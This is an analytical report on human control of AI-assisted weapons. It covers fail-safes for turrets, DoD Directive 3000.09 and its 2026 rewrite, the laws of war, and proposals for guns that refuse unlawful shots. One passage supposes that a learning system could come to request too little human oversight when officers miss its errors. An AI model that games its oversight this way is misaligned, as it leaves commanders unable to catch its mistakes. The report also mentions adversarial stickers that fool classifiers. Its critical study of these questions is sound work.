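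When a rifle's fire control loses power, the rifle can fall back on its ordinary trigger, because the person who needs the shot is already holding it. The operator of a remotely controlled turret is somewhere else, so firing it by hand means sending someone to the gun, possibly under attack. Blocking fire after a power loss is therefore easier to justify on the turret, at least when its crew has other weapons.

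If a connection between computers fails several times in a row, the Department of Defense handbook requires the system to alert the operator and stop sending safety-critical data until it has run diagnostic checks (clause E.8.4). A turret needs more than an alert, because the operator's order to stop travels over the broken link. It is safer for permission to fire to lapse unless the turret keeps receiving it. If permission lapsed after a fifth of a second, a gun firing 850 rounds a minute would fire about three more rounds. The turret also shouldn't resume an old engagement by itself when the link returns, which is why the MK 48 requires approval before the gun follows the computer again.

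The Department of Defense handbook forbids safety-critical functions from running on inputs the system can't verify (clause E.8.7). Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong. A third allows a vote, though two sensors with the same flaw will outvote a good one. Redundancy also failed in an experimental F-16, where each computer channel flagged the others as failed. The aircraft didn't switch to its backup because its designers hadn't anticipated two channels failing at once (clause E.3.17). On a turret, a faulty position sensor could keep the motors turning, and clause E.8.1 requires designers to prevent such runaway movement.

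An operator who doesn't respond may be undecided, injured or cut off, and the machine often can't tell which. NATO asks whether a design requires an operator's response before it begins any critical sequence (clause 4.7.2), a requirement that favours holding fire. Holding fire is the right default against a person or an occupied boat, because silence doesn't show whether the operator wants a hit, a warning or no shot. A commander who wants a ship's defences to fire at incoming missiles without an operator's response should authorise that beforehand, and the console should show that the authorisation is active.

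### Authority that shifts with conditions

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, 2022) proposes varying the number of human checks with the AI's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, rather than requiring the same checks in every situation. The proposal is meant for large battles in which software searches satellite images and finds thousands of targets a day, more than analysts could inspect without delay.

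Their design rates confidence and risk tolerance as low, moderate or high, and assigns a level of human involvement to each of the nine combinations. If both are low, a person verifies every stage. If both are high, software finds the target, chooses a weapon and checks for danger to civilians and friendly forces. At the moderate level, a person steps in when the software's confidence or its risk assessment does not meet a strict threshold. A person always makes the final decision to fire.

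To avoid sudden jumps between levels, the design uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the authors' example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high. Four of the nine rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Minimum involvement scores 0, moderate 0.5 and maximum 1. If one of the four rules calls for minimum involvement, two for moderate and one for maximum, the result is

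0.25 × (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.5

which means moderate involvement. The system would choose the minimum below 0.25 and the maximum above 0.75.

The weakest input is the AI's confidence. The classifier's scores for the targets on its list must add up to 1, so an object that isn't on the list can still get a high score as one that is. Similarly, in the robot experiments, an assistant became certain of a wrong goal because the right one was missing. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer may fail on partly hidden ones in winter. But if the classifier is confident and wrong, their design removes checks that could catch the mistake.

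Confidence also measures only whether the software has identified an object correctly, not what the commander wants to do about it. At the minimum level, software also matches the target with an effect, such as destroying or disrupting it, so human intent enters only at the final authorisation. If 2,000 targets a day reached one officer working around the clock, each would get about 43 seconds. Lowrance and colleagues propose sharing this work among several officers and headquarters, which would give each target more time.

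The commander's knob raises the same question as the fault table, because the person who sets the risk tolerance isn't always the one who bears the risk. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun has good reason to accept more mistakes, but some of them may kill civilians. The design also lets the level of checking vary between targets. Under NATO's rule against silent mode changes, the officer who gives final approval should be told which checks people have performed and which they have skipped.

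Lowrance and colleagues present a design without test results. They suggest that a later version could learn how much oversight to request, with a penalty whenever a person had to correct its decision. Such a system could learn to request too little oversight if tired officers miss its mistakes, since it would not be penalised for them.

According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, US programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons within the ordinary safety process, but some older software rules still fit AI poorly. NATO requires every line of code to correspond to a design requirement and a test (clause 4.10.7), but a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on learned numbers, which don't correspond to individual requirements.

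In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) suggest keeping the confidence thresholds and authorisation rules outside the learned model, in software that the armed forces control. People could then reject the model's output or replace the model without losing those rules. The proposal is conceptual and concerns command systems rather than guns. Wei and Shu point out that shutting down whenever a model is unavailable may be safer than carrying on, but leaves a force vulnerable if it has no substitute for the model.

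Even when the rules are separate from the model, a supplier's update can make them less accurate by changing how often the model is wrong at a given level of confidence. A threshold that worked for the old version may let through more mistakes with the new one, so the armed forces would have to retest it after each update before relying on it to decide when a person needs to check.

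## What military policy and the law require of human control

Safety standards describe how a weapons programme should find and reduce hazards, while policy and law determine how much control a person must keep. The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. It covers the department's own weapons and forces, so it doesn't bind police forces, hunters or other countries. Its list of covered bodies also omits the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security.

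The directive's general rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it never defines "appropriate". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the 2012 version neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The 2023 version doesn't require one either.

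### The operator's intentions in Directive 3000.09

Paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive is the rule closest to the intent problem. It requires a weapon to complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Of these constraints, the 2012 version included only time.

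Read strictly, this rule connects the operator's intentions to when and where the weapon engages, not to the purpose of the shot. A captain could argue that "stay 80 yards clear of the bow" is one of the "operational constraints" the rule also covers. Even so, the weapon has to stop or ask only when it can't meet a constraint, and it must first detect that it can't. A gun that can't represent a deliberate miss could hit the boat within the permitted time and area without detecting a problem.

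The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. If aim steering turned a warning shot into a hit, the captain would say that the people aboard were never meant to be targets. The weapon's developers could reply that the gun had engaged the boat the operator locked onto. The captain's reading seems better, because the definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage that goes beyond the commander's intent. But the definition would be clearer if it mentioned the intended effect as well as the intended target.

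The definition of failure is broader because it includes a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed", and it lists faulty interaction between human and machine as a cause. A gun that worked as designed but not as its operator intended could therefore count as having failed.

The directive's rules on interfaces require controls to be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Controls must also give clear feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching "system functions" on and off. The word "functions" matters because an operator who can switch off aim steering alone can still fire a warning shot, which is impossible if the only option is to switch off the whole weapon. The directive sets no time limit for switching a function off, but it requires that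 operators of supervised autonomous weapons be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which for a single bullet means before it leaves the barrel.

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that, if they lost their communications link, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule. Under it, a weapon meant to pick its own targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and would usually need senior approval. But that classification depends on how the designers intend the weapon to function, whereas the 2012 rule required them to design the weapon not to behave this way. Neither version specifically requires a weapon that loses its link to abandon a target already selected, although the operator may have changed their mind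 and have no way to stop the attack.

The two versions also set different standards for testing and training. In 2012, these had to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, matched their operators' intentions and were robust against failure. In 2023, they only have to provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, because even if a gun fired 300 warning shots in trials and none hit the target vessel, the true rate of hits could be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, and trials can't provide any confidence about warning shots unless they include them.

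### Whether a rifle that steers its aim is covered

The directive excludes unguided munitions, including ordinary bullets, but probably not the equipment that aims them, because it covers weapon systems as well as munitions. Trigger gating fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon almost word for word, because the machine times a shot at a target that the operator selected. The definition doesn't mention moving a rifle's barrel, but its list of functions is explicitly incomplete, so a rifle that tracks a selected target and turns its barrel toward it is probably semi-autonomous too.

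Autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The table applies these rules to the kinds of weapon described earlier.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight that tracks targets and shows where to aim | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
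| Rifle that times the shot | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Rifle that steers its barrel | Operator | Probably semi-autonomous | No |
| Turret that finds targets, aims and waits for approval | Operator, by approving | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised turret that fires at drones unprompted to defend a staffed base | Machine | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it is for urgent or mass attacks |
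| The same turret, set to fire at people unprompted | Machine | Autonomous | Yes |

A steered rifle would still need realistic testing, a safety programme under the military standard, trained operators and a legal review, and officials should record why it doesn't need senior approval. But the senior review is where the directive expressly requires officials to check that a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to non-targets, consistent with the commander's and operator's intent. A rifle that could defeat a warning shot would skip that check because a person chose the target.

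The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 version omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review.

Outsiders can't easily tell how the review works in practice. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In 2023, Breaking Defense concluded from one Pentagon statement that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver, but it found later statements ambiguous.

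### The 2026 rewrite and the dispute over definitions

In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version of the directive as the latest. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 rules may no longer be current in December 2026.

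The memorandum requires AI systems to be steerable and controllable. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". This comes closer to addressing the operator's intent than anything in the 2023 directive. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A gun could be controllable in this sense and still hit a boat that its operator meant to miss, because nobody can correct a shot after it has landed.

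The memorandum also seeks to prevent any company from disabling or materially changing an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions".

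In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried rewrite could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to restrict US bases.

Analysts disagree about how far the rewrite should go. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that assigns targets to drones may make the decision to strike, although people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Just Security article argues that the existing definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*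 reports that a House committee wants the directive to cover mission planning as well.

CSIS argues convincingly that software can make the important decision long before a weapon fires, but its definition still depends on whether a machine selects the target. Under that definition, a rifle whose user selects the target would remain semi-autonomous, no matter how much the rifle changed the shot.

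A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require ways to intervene or terminate, "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control", and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A soldier needs manual control to aim a warning shot with a steered rifle, but if the law guaranteed it only after a fault, it wouldn't help when the steering was working properly. The repository could be more useful, since a warning shot that hit someone would count as unintended behaviour even if nothing had broken.

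Pressure to field weapons quickly has grown. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a memo dated 5 November 2026, told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". They must send these records to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which signed the SMASH contract in October.

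Recording the risks of delay is reasonable, because a base that waits months for a working defence may lose people to a drone. But Vincent mentions no matching record of the risks of approving a weapon too soon. If an official delayed approval of a rifle sight to find out how it handles warning shots, the delay would be recorded under "risk of inaction", but approving the sight without checking would create no such entry. The memo still provides for legal reviews. It covers permission to use equipment, not the decision to fire, but a sight approved for use against drones stays on the rifle when the soldier faces people.

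### The duty to cancel an attack

The law of war assumes that someone can stop an attack after it has begun. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. Under paragraph 2(b), attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

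The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regards the duty to cancel as part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

To carry out this duty, the operator needs up-to-date information and a control that works in time. Suppose an operator calls for a shot and the system waits two seconds for a predicted hit. If a child steps into the line of fire after 1.5 seconds, the operator has half a second to withdraw consent. That may be enough time to release a trigger but not to find a menu. The engineering rule that one action must cancel a hazardous process therefore helps the operator meet the legal duty.

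When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it stated that this duty applies only to people with the authority and "practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. That is fair to a soldier who can't stop an attack, but it means a weapon's design affects who has the duty. If a turret has no control for stopping a burst, its operator can't be expected to stop one, and responsibility falls more heavily on the people who chose to field the turret or to use it in that situation.

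Article 57 doesn't require that an operator be able to make a weapon miss on purpose. A turret that could only hit its target or hold fire might comply if someone could cancel the attack.

Paragraph 2(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. Unlike a warning shot, this warning tells civilians about an attack, perhaps by radio or leaflet, so that they can protect themselves. USS Spruance gave the Touska both kinds of warning when it told the crew to leave the engine room and fired warning shots, although different rules apply to stopping ships at sea.

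### When a warning shot is required, allowed or forbidden

The Coast Guard statute is unusual in requiring a warning shot. The person in command may skip it only after determining that it would unreasonably endanger people or property nearby. A cutter's fire control therefore has to support both an intentional miss and a decision not to fire the warning shot.

Police follow different rules. The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, adopted in 1990, require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning before using firearms, with enough time for people to respond. Officers may omit the warning if it would put them or others in danger or would be clearly pointless. The warning doesn't have to be a shot, and shouting is usually enough. The principles are a widely used standard but not a treaty.

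They also limit firing at people mainly to cases involving a threat of death or serious injury. If a steered rifle turned an officer's warning shot into a hit, the officer might have used lethal force in a situation that didn't justify it.

Some authorities forbid warning shots because the bullet may hit someone or something unintended. The Department of Homeland Security's 2018 policy on force generally bars its officers from firing them, with exceptions for work at sea. The Coast Guard, which is part of the department, can therefore be required to fire a warning shot when another of the department's agencies would be forbidden to.

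The IIHL's Sanremo handbook offers model rules that those who write the orders for a mission can adapt to permit or prohibit particular actions. A soldier may therefore be allowed to fire warning shots on one mission but not on the next, even with the same rifle.

These differences mean that no single default mode suits every user.

| User | Rule on warning shots | Default that would suit them |
|---|---|---|
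| Cutter crew stopping a boat | Normally required before firing at it | Warning fire, with a deliberate step to disabling fire |
| Soldier at a checkpoint | Depends on the mission's orders | Ordinary fire, with no gating or steering |
| Police officer | Must give a warning if possible; some agencies forbid a shot | Ordinary fire, with no warning-shot mode |
| Crew defending a base against drones | Nobody aboard to warn | Assisted fire that aims to hit |

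It is better for each unit to set the default according to its orders, and for the weapon to display it, than for every weapon to start in the same mode. If all weapons started in assisted fire, a checkpoint soldier who forgot to change the setting could kill a driver, and starting them all in warning fire would make the base crew's first shots miss an incoming drone. A soldier who goes from drone defence to a checkpoint would need to change the setting as part of the handover, because the rifle has no means of detecting that the orders have changed.

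### The Geneva talks

Governments have tried for more than a decade to agree on international rules for autonomous weapons. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

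The legal news site Jurist reports that a group of experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether to make it binding. The same group adopted a report in September that Løvold calls heavily watered down. The November mandate commits nobody to a rule on human intervention or on deactivating a weapon, because the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed.

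Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Supporters argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were at least open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

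Article 57 partly supports Russia's argument, since it already requires attackers to stop when they learn that an attack would be unlawful. But it doesn't specify what controls a weapon must have or how quickly they must work, which a new protocol could do. Even a strong protocol might not cover fire control. The UN guidance that Jurist cites describes autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A rifle whose user picks the target and pulls the trigger doesn't fit that description, even if the rifle moves the barrel between those two steps.

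### Human control and human command

The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. An influential 2018 definition of this phrase, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for what it does.

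These conditions help explain what goes wrong when a rifle steers a warning shot into someone. Investigators could trace the shot to the soldier who locked the target and pulled the trigger, although the soldier might not have understood how the rifle steers shots. But the rifle didn't respond to the soldier's reason for aiming to one side. A standard that required only an accountable person would not address this failure, and could leave the soldier answerable for a shot that the machine had changed.

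The phrase "meaningful human command", from the title of a 2023 paper by S. Kate Devitt, shifts the emphasis from the person handling the weapon to the person giving the orders. US policy already tends to share this emphasis. The White House memorandum repeatedly refers to the chain of command, and the Senate committee's draft refers to "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

Command is the more realistic standard when nobody has time to approve each shot. A captain facing a salvo of missiles can decide in advance what the ship's defences may engage, where and for how long, and can answer for that decision. The standard also allows for cases where the operator's wishes shouldn't prevail, such as when the captain orders a warning and a frightened gunner aims at the boat.

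But command is a poor substitute for control in a slower encounter with people. Even if the chain of command is intact, the orders are lawful and the commander is accountable, the gun could still override the gunner's decision to miss. A commander may also be too far away to see that a driver has raised their hands. A useful test for such encounters would require that the commander's order reach the weapon as a specific instruction, such as a warning shot at a stated distance, and that the person at the weapon be able to stop it from firing. The MK 48 largely meets this test, because its operator enters the captain's 80 yards as a distance from the bow and still decides whether to fire.

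## Proposals for weapons that refuse the shooter

Sometimes a weapon should defeat its operator's intent, as when a gunner ignores the captain's order to warn. Several researchers have proposed weapons that would block unlawful or mistaken shots on their own. Besides predicting where the round will go, which is all a gated trigger has to do, these weapons would have to recognise what the round will hit and work out whether the shooter is allowed to hit it.

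### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots that choose their own targets. The governor checks each attack the robot's software proposes against a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. The prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. The obligations come from the orders for the mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys in a certain area. The robot may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it.

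*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) sets out who may overrule the governor. One operator can use a single command to stop the robot from firing, without having to read an explanation first. Making it fire after the governor has refused takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator first sees each rule that the shot would break, with the reasons, and has to tick it off. Requiring two people is stricter than the two-action rule in the safety standards, which one person can satisfy.

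The logic that combines these commands makes an override reverse whatever the governor has decided, so an override meant to stop an attack could later permit one. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a truck and the operator overrides it to stop the attack. If the truck then parks beside a hospital, the governor changes its decision to "do not fire", and an override still in force would reverse that into permission to fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the system applied it again whenever the governor changed its decision. Separate controls for permitting and stopping fire would be safer. Arkin described the override to Communications of the ACM as two functions, and compared the one that stops fire to "a big red button".

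The design also records who is responsible. Before a mission, the operator enters a name, military ID number and date of last training, accepts each obligation in turn, and types their name to take responsibility. The system logs any override of a refusal and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues expect these reports to make operators think carefully. The reports could also make operators too cautious, because the design doesn't include one for cases where an operator accepts a wrong refusal and friendly soldiers die as a result. The researchers also suggest leaving out the option to override refusals, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

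An experimenter played a new user to test the part of the system that advises operators. It correctly advised that the mission's orders called for attacking a group of fighters, but that the law forbade attacking them in a cemetery. In a separate simulation, the governor stopped an uncrewed aircraft from attacking a similar group. Both trials tested only the system's reasoning, on the assumption that it could identify the fighters and the cemetery. Later experiments would have to test whether the advice makes real operators obey the law more often.

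### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of a "maximally-just" system. Such a system must reason about everything that is ethically permissible, including whether harm to civilians is proportionate, and they consider this prone to error. Their "minimally-just" alternative only has to recognise what a weapon must not hit, such as a red cross, a protected site or someone surrendering. People choose the target in the usual way. If the weapon then detects something protected in the area it is about to hit, it abandons the order, follows a fail-safe instruction and logs the event.

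The weapon does this only when the protected object is unexpected. If planners already know that a building bears a red cross and have approved the attack anyway, perhaps because fighters are shooting from it, the weapon carries out the order. People therefore still make the legal judgment, and the machine checks the facts they relied on. This would suit one of the accidents Galliott and Scholz mention, in which a guided bomb hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. A camera can detect a train that the planners didn't expect, but the designers would have to include passenger trains on the weapon's list.

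### Limited-target firearms

Zaid Al-Ali's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (Verfassungsblog, March 2026) extends the idea to guns that soldiers and civilians carry. A "limited-target firearm" would use the sensors and target recognition of modern fire control to lock the trigger when the gun points at a "blatantly illegal" target. The shooter would otherwise keep control. Al-Ali suggests that governments first fund research and favour such guns in their purchasing. If the guns prove reliable and effective, legislators could eventually require the feature in all new firearms.

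Al-Ali compares this to automatic emergency braking, which many legal systems require in new cars. The car brakes if its sensors detect a likely crash and the driver doesn't respond in time. The comparison works well for a soldier who panics and fires at a shadow that is really a child, because the soldier, like the driver, doesn't want the outcome. It works less well for a school shooter, who wants to kill and may spend weeks looking for a way around the lock. Mistakes are also more dangerous with a gun lock. Needless braking usually just delays the driver for a moment, but someone whose gun locks by mistake could be killed because they can't fire.

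Another comparison is with the fittings on medical gas supplies, whose shapes make it physically impossible to connect the wrong gas in place of oxygen. But a fitting doesn't have to classify anything, whereas a gun would have to recognise its target from a camera image, often in bad light.

### Prototypes and related products

Al-Ali reports no prototype. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, wrote software for a similar idea but ran it only in two simulations. Their program treats killing an innocent person as wrong because the victim can no longer pursue any goals. It locks the gun unless it can prove that the doctrine of double effect permits the shooting. This ethical principle can allow a harmful act if the person intends only its good effects and the good sufficiently outweighs the harm.

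On a laptop, the program took less than a second to prove that it must lock an attacker's gun, and three seconds to prove that it must not lock a gun used to kill the attacker and save four police officers. Faster computers and better code would shorten both times, but if a gun stays locked until the proof is complete, the person with a lawful reason to shoot waits longer. The program also needs each person's intent as an input, which a sensor on a gun can't measure directly.

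*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes what appears to be the closest thing to a working version, an Australian system called Athena AI. Its designers built on the minimally-just proposal from the start. The software alerts the operator when it detects non-combatants, protected symbols, injuries or signs of surrender. It doesn't block the shot, so a false alarm takes up some of the operator's time and attention but doesn't prevent a lawful attack.

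Roberson and colleagues explain how lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote a 70-page framework for the system, but they give no error rates. They also aren't independent, since co-author Bornstein works for the company and co-author Scholz helped write the minimally-just proposal. A product summary from Athena AI (2023) still describes the software as decision support. Software that can recognise people to spare can also help find people to attack, and the company has also licensed software that recognises weapons and poses at night for use on a military drone, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Red Cat Partners with Athena AI for Artificial intelligence, Computer Vision*.

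Smart guns check who is holding them, but not where they are pointed. Cohen uses one of these guns, the Biofire model, as the main example in a legal analysis.

The US military has no specific requirement that targeting software recognise aid workers, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The article proposes pass/fail tests in which software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Such tests would supply some of the evidence that proposals for weapons that refuse the shooter lack. But software that never recommended a strike would pass, so testers would also need to count the lawful strikes it wrongly rejected.

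### How many lawful shots a veto would block

Even an accurate system blocks many lawful shots if unlawful ones are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people try to fire 100,000 shots, of which 100 are unlawful. A system that blocks 95% of unlawful shots and wrongly blocks 1% of lawful ones would prevent 95 unlawful shots and block 999 lawful ones. That is about 10.5 lawful shots blocked for each unlawful shot prevented. In general, the ratio is

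f × (1 − p) ÷ (s × p)

where p is the share of attempted shots that are unlawful, s is the share of unlawful shots that the system blocks, and f is the share of lawful shots that it blocks by mistake. The table shows the ratio when s is 95%.

| Unlawful share of attempted shots | 0.1% of lawful shots blocked | 1% of lawful shots blocked | 5% of lawful shots blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
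| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.5 | 105 | 526 |

Catching every unlawful shot would lower the middle figure only from 10.5 to 10, while cutting wrongful blocks by a factor of ten would lower it to about 1. A designer therefore has much more to gain from preventing wrongful blocks.

These figures don't measure how many lives are saved or lost. Most civilian shots are at paper targets or animals, and blocking one does little harm. Suppose that one lawful shot in 100 is needed to save a life, or 999 shots in the example. If the system makes mistakes equally often in every situation, it blocks about 10 of them. But people often need these shots at close range, in the dark or in a crowd, where recognition is hardest. If the system blocks 20% of them, its overall rate of wrongful blocks could still be 1%, but it would block about 200 shots needed to save a life, more than twice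 the number of unlawful shots it prevents.

Pulling the trigger again may not help, because a system that has mistaken an attacker for a bystander will probably make the same mistake a second later. A low error rate on a sunny firing range is weak evidence of the error rate in a dark hallway. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects more generally to treating reliability as a simple measure. To show with 95% confidence that a gun wrongly blocks fewer than one lawful shot in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 lawful shots with none blocked, and they would have to repeat the test in each important setting.

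Al-Ali accepts that the guns would make mistakes and argues that the test should be whether they reduce harm overall, as with self-driving cars. The test is reasonable, but Al-Ali offers no figures for either side of the comparison.

### Self-defence

Better recognition wouldn't remove all of these mistakes, because the same target can be lawful for one shooter and unlawful for another. A police officer who confronts a teenager firing a rifle in a school has to aim at a teenager in a school, just as the attacker does. A gun that locked whenever it was aimed at a teenager in a school would stop both. Al-Ali counts self-defence among the legitimate uses of firearms but doesn't explain how the gun would recognise it. Bringsjord and colleagues allow for it, but only by requiring their system to determine people's intentions.

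People find such scenes difficult too. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a child crouched by a road who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. In 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, but it went to the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos writes that an AI pointing out contradictions in the evidence might have changed the outcome, but that a person should still make the decision. This is an argument for alerts like Athena's rather than a veto, at least in close combat.

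### False emblems

If weapons won't fire at a red cross, fighters have a reason to paint one on their trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a war crime, and that planners can ask the Red Cross whether a marked site is genuine. Once the planners know that an emblem is false, it is no longer unexpected, and the weapon will attack. This could work for a missile strike planned hours ahead, but a soldier under fire from a man wearing a false armband has no time to ask.

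An enemy could also fool the software without fooling people. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling wear on stop signs, and an image classifier mistook every one for a 45-mph speed limit sign. The same trick might hide a real red cross from a weapon. Another team then found that software which first locates a sign in the whole scene, as a weapon would have to, still recognised every altered sign. This is encouraging, but tests on road signs don't show how well the software would cope with smoke, damage or a determined enemy.

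*A next generation protective emblem* proposes a signal that machines can read and authenticate, which would make copying harder. Just Security warns that existing proposals of this kind face high technical hurdles to widespread adoption. Until such a signal is widely adopted, a weapon that required authentication would not protect hospitals that have only a painted emblem.

### Moral skill and displacement

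Another objection is that people who rely on a machine to make moral decisions may lose the ability to make them. Galliott and Scholz raise this against maximally-just systems, whose operators might be unable to cope if the system failed. Their own proposal is open to the same objection. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020), a later chapter, lists "Complacency and Responsibility Transfer" among the proposal's possible consequences. Soldiers might start to treat an unlocked trigger as evidence that a shot is lawful, a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

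Al-Ali replies that targeting civilians is unambiguously wrong and that the law already limits people's choices for the sake of others' safety. This justifies the restriction but doesn't show that shooters would stay careful. The effect of carelessness depends on what share of bad shots the gun blocks. If it blocks 95%, shooters would have to attempt more than 20 times as many bad shots for more to get through than with an ordinary gun. If it blocks only half, they would have to attempt just over twice as many.

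People might also switch to other weapons. Al-Ali answers that many killings are impulsive, and that a soldier whose rifle locks when aimed at a child is unlikely to draw a pistol and shoot the child instead. That is plausible for panic and mistakes, but someone planning a massacre could choose an older gun, because the proposed mandate would cover only newly made ones. Buyers may also avoid the new guns. Cohen cites a 2019 Johns Hopkins survey in which most gun owners supported the sale of smart guns but were unlikely to buy one. Blocher (2025) argues that law and markets sometimes deter gun-safety innovation as well as drive it.

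Bringsjord and colleagues propose putting the AI outside the gun as well, to deal with attackers who use unmodified guns. In a city full of sensors, it could detect armed attackers on their way and obstruct them. That would make it harder to evade the safeguard by switching to an unmodified gun, but it would also require watching everyone else in the city.

### Control over the list

Whoever writes the list of forbidden targets gains power over everyone who carries the weapon. A government could add its own police to the list, or remove a group it wanted its soldiers to attack. Al-Ali notes that many Americans fear a slippery slope to population control. Bringsjord and colleagues want their system to follow ethics even where local law departs widely from standard Western ethical theories, so someone has to decide whose ethics the gun enforces.

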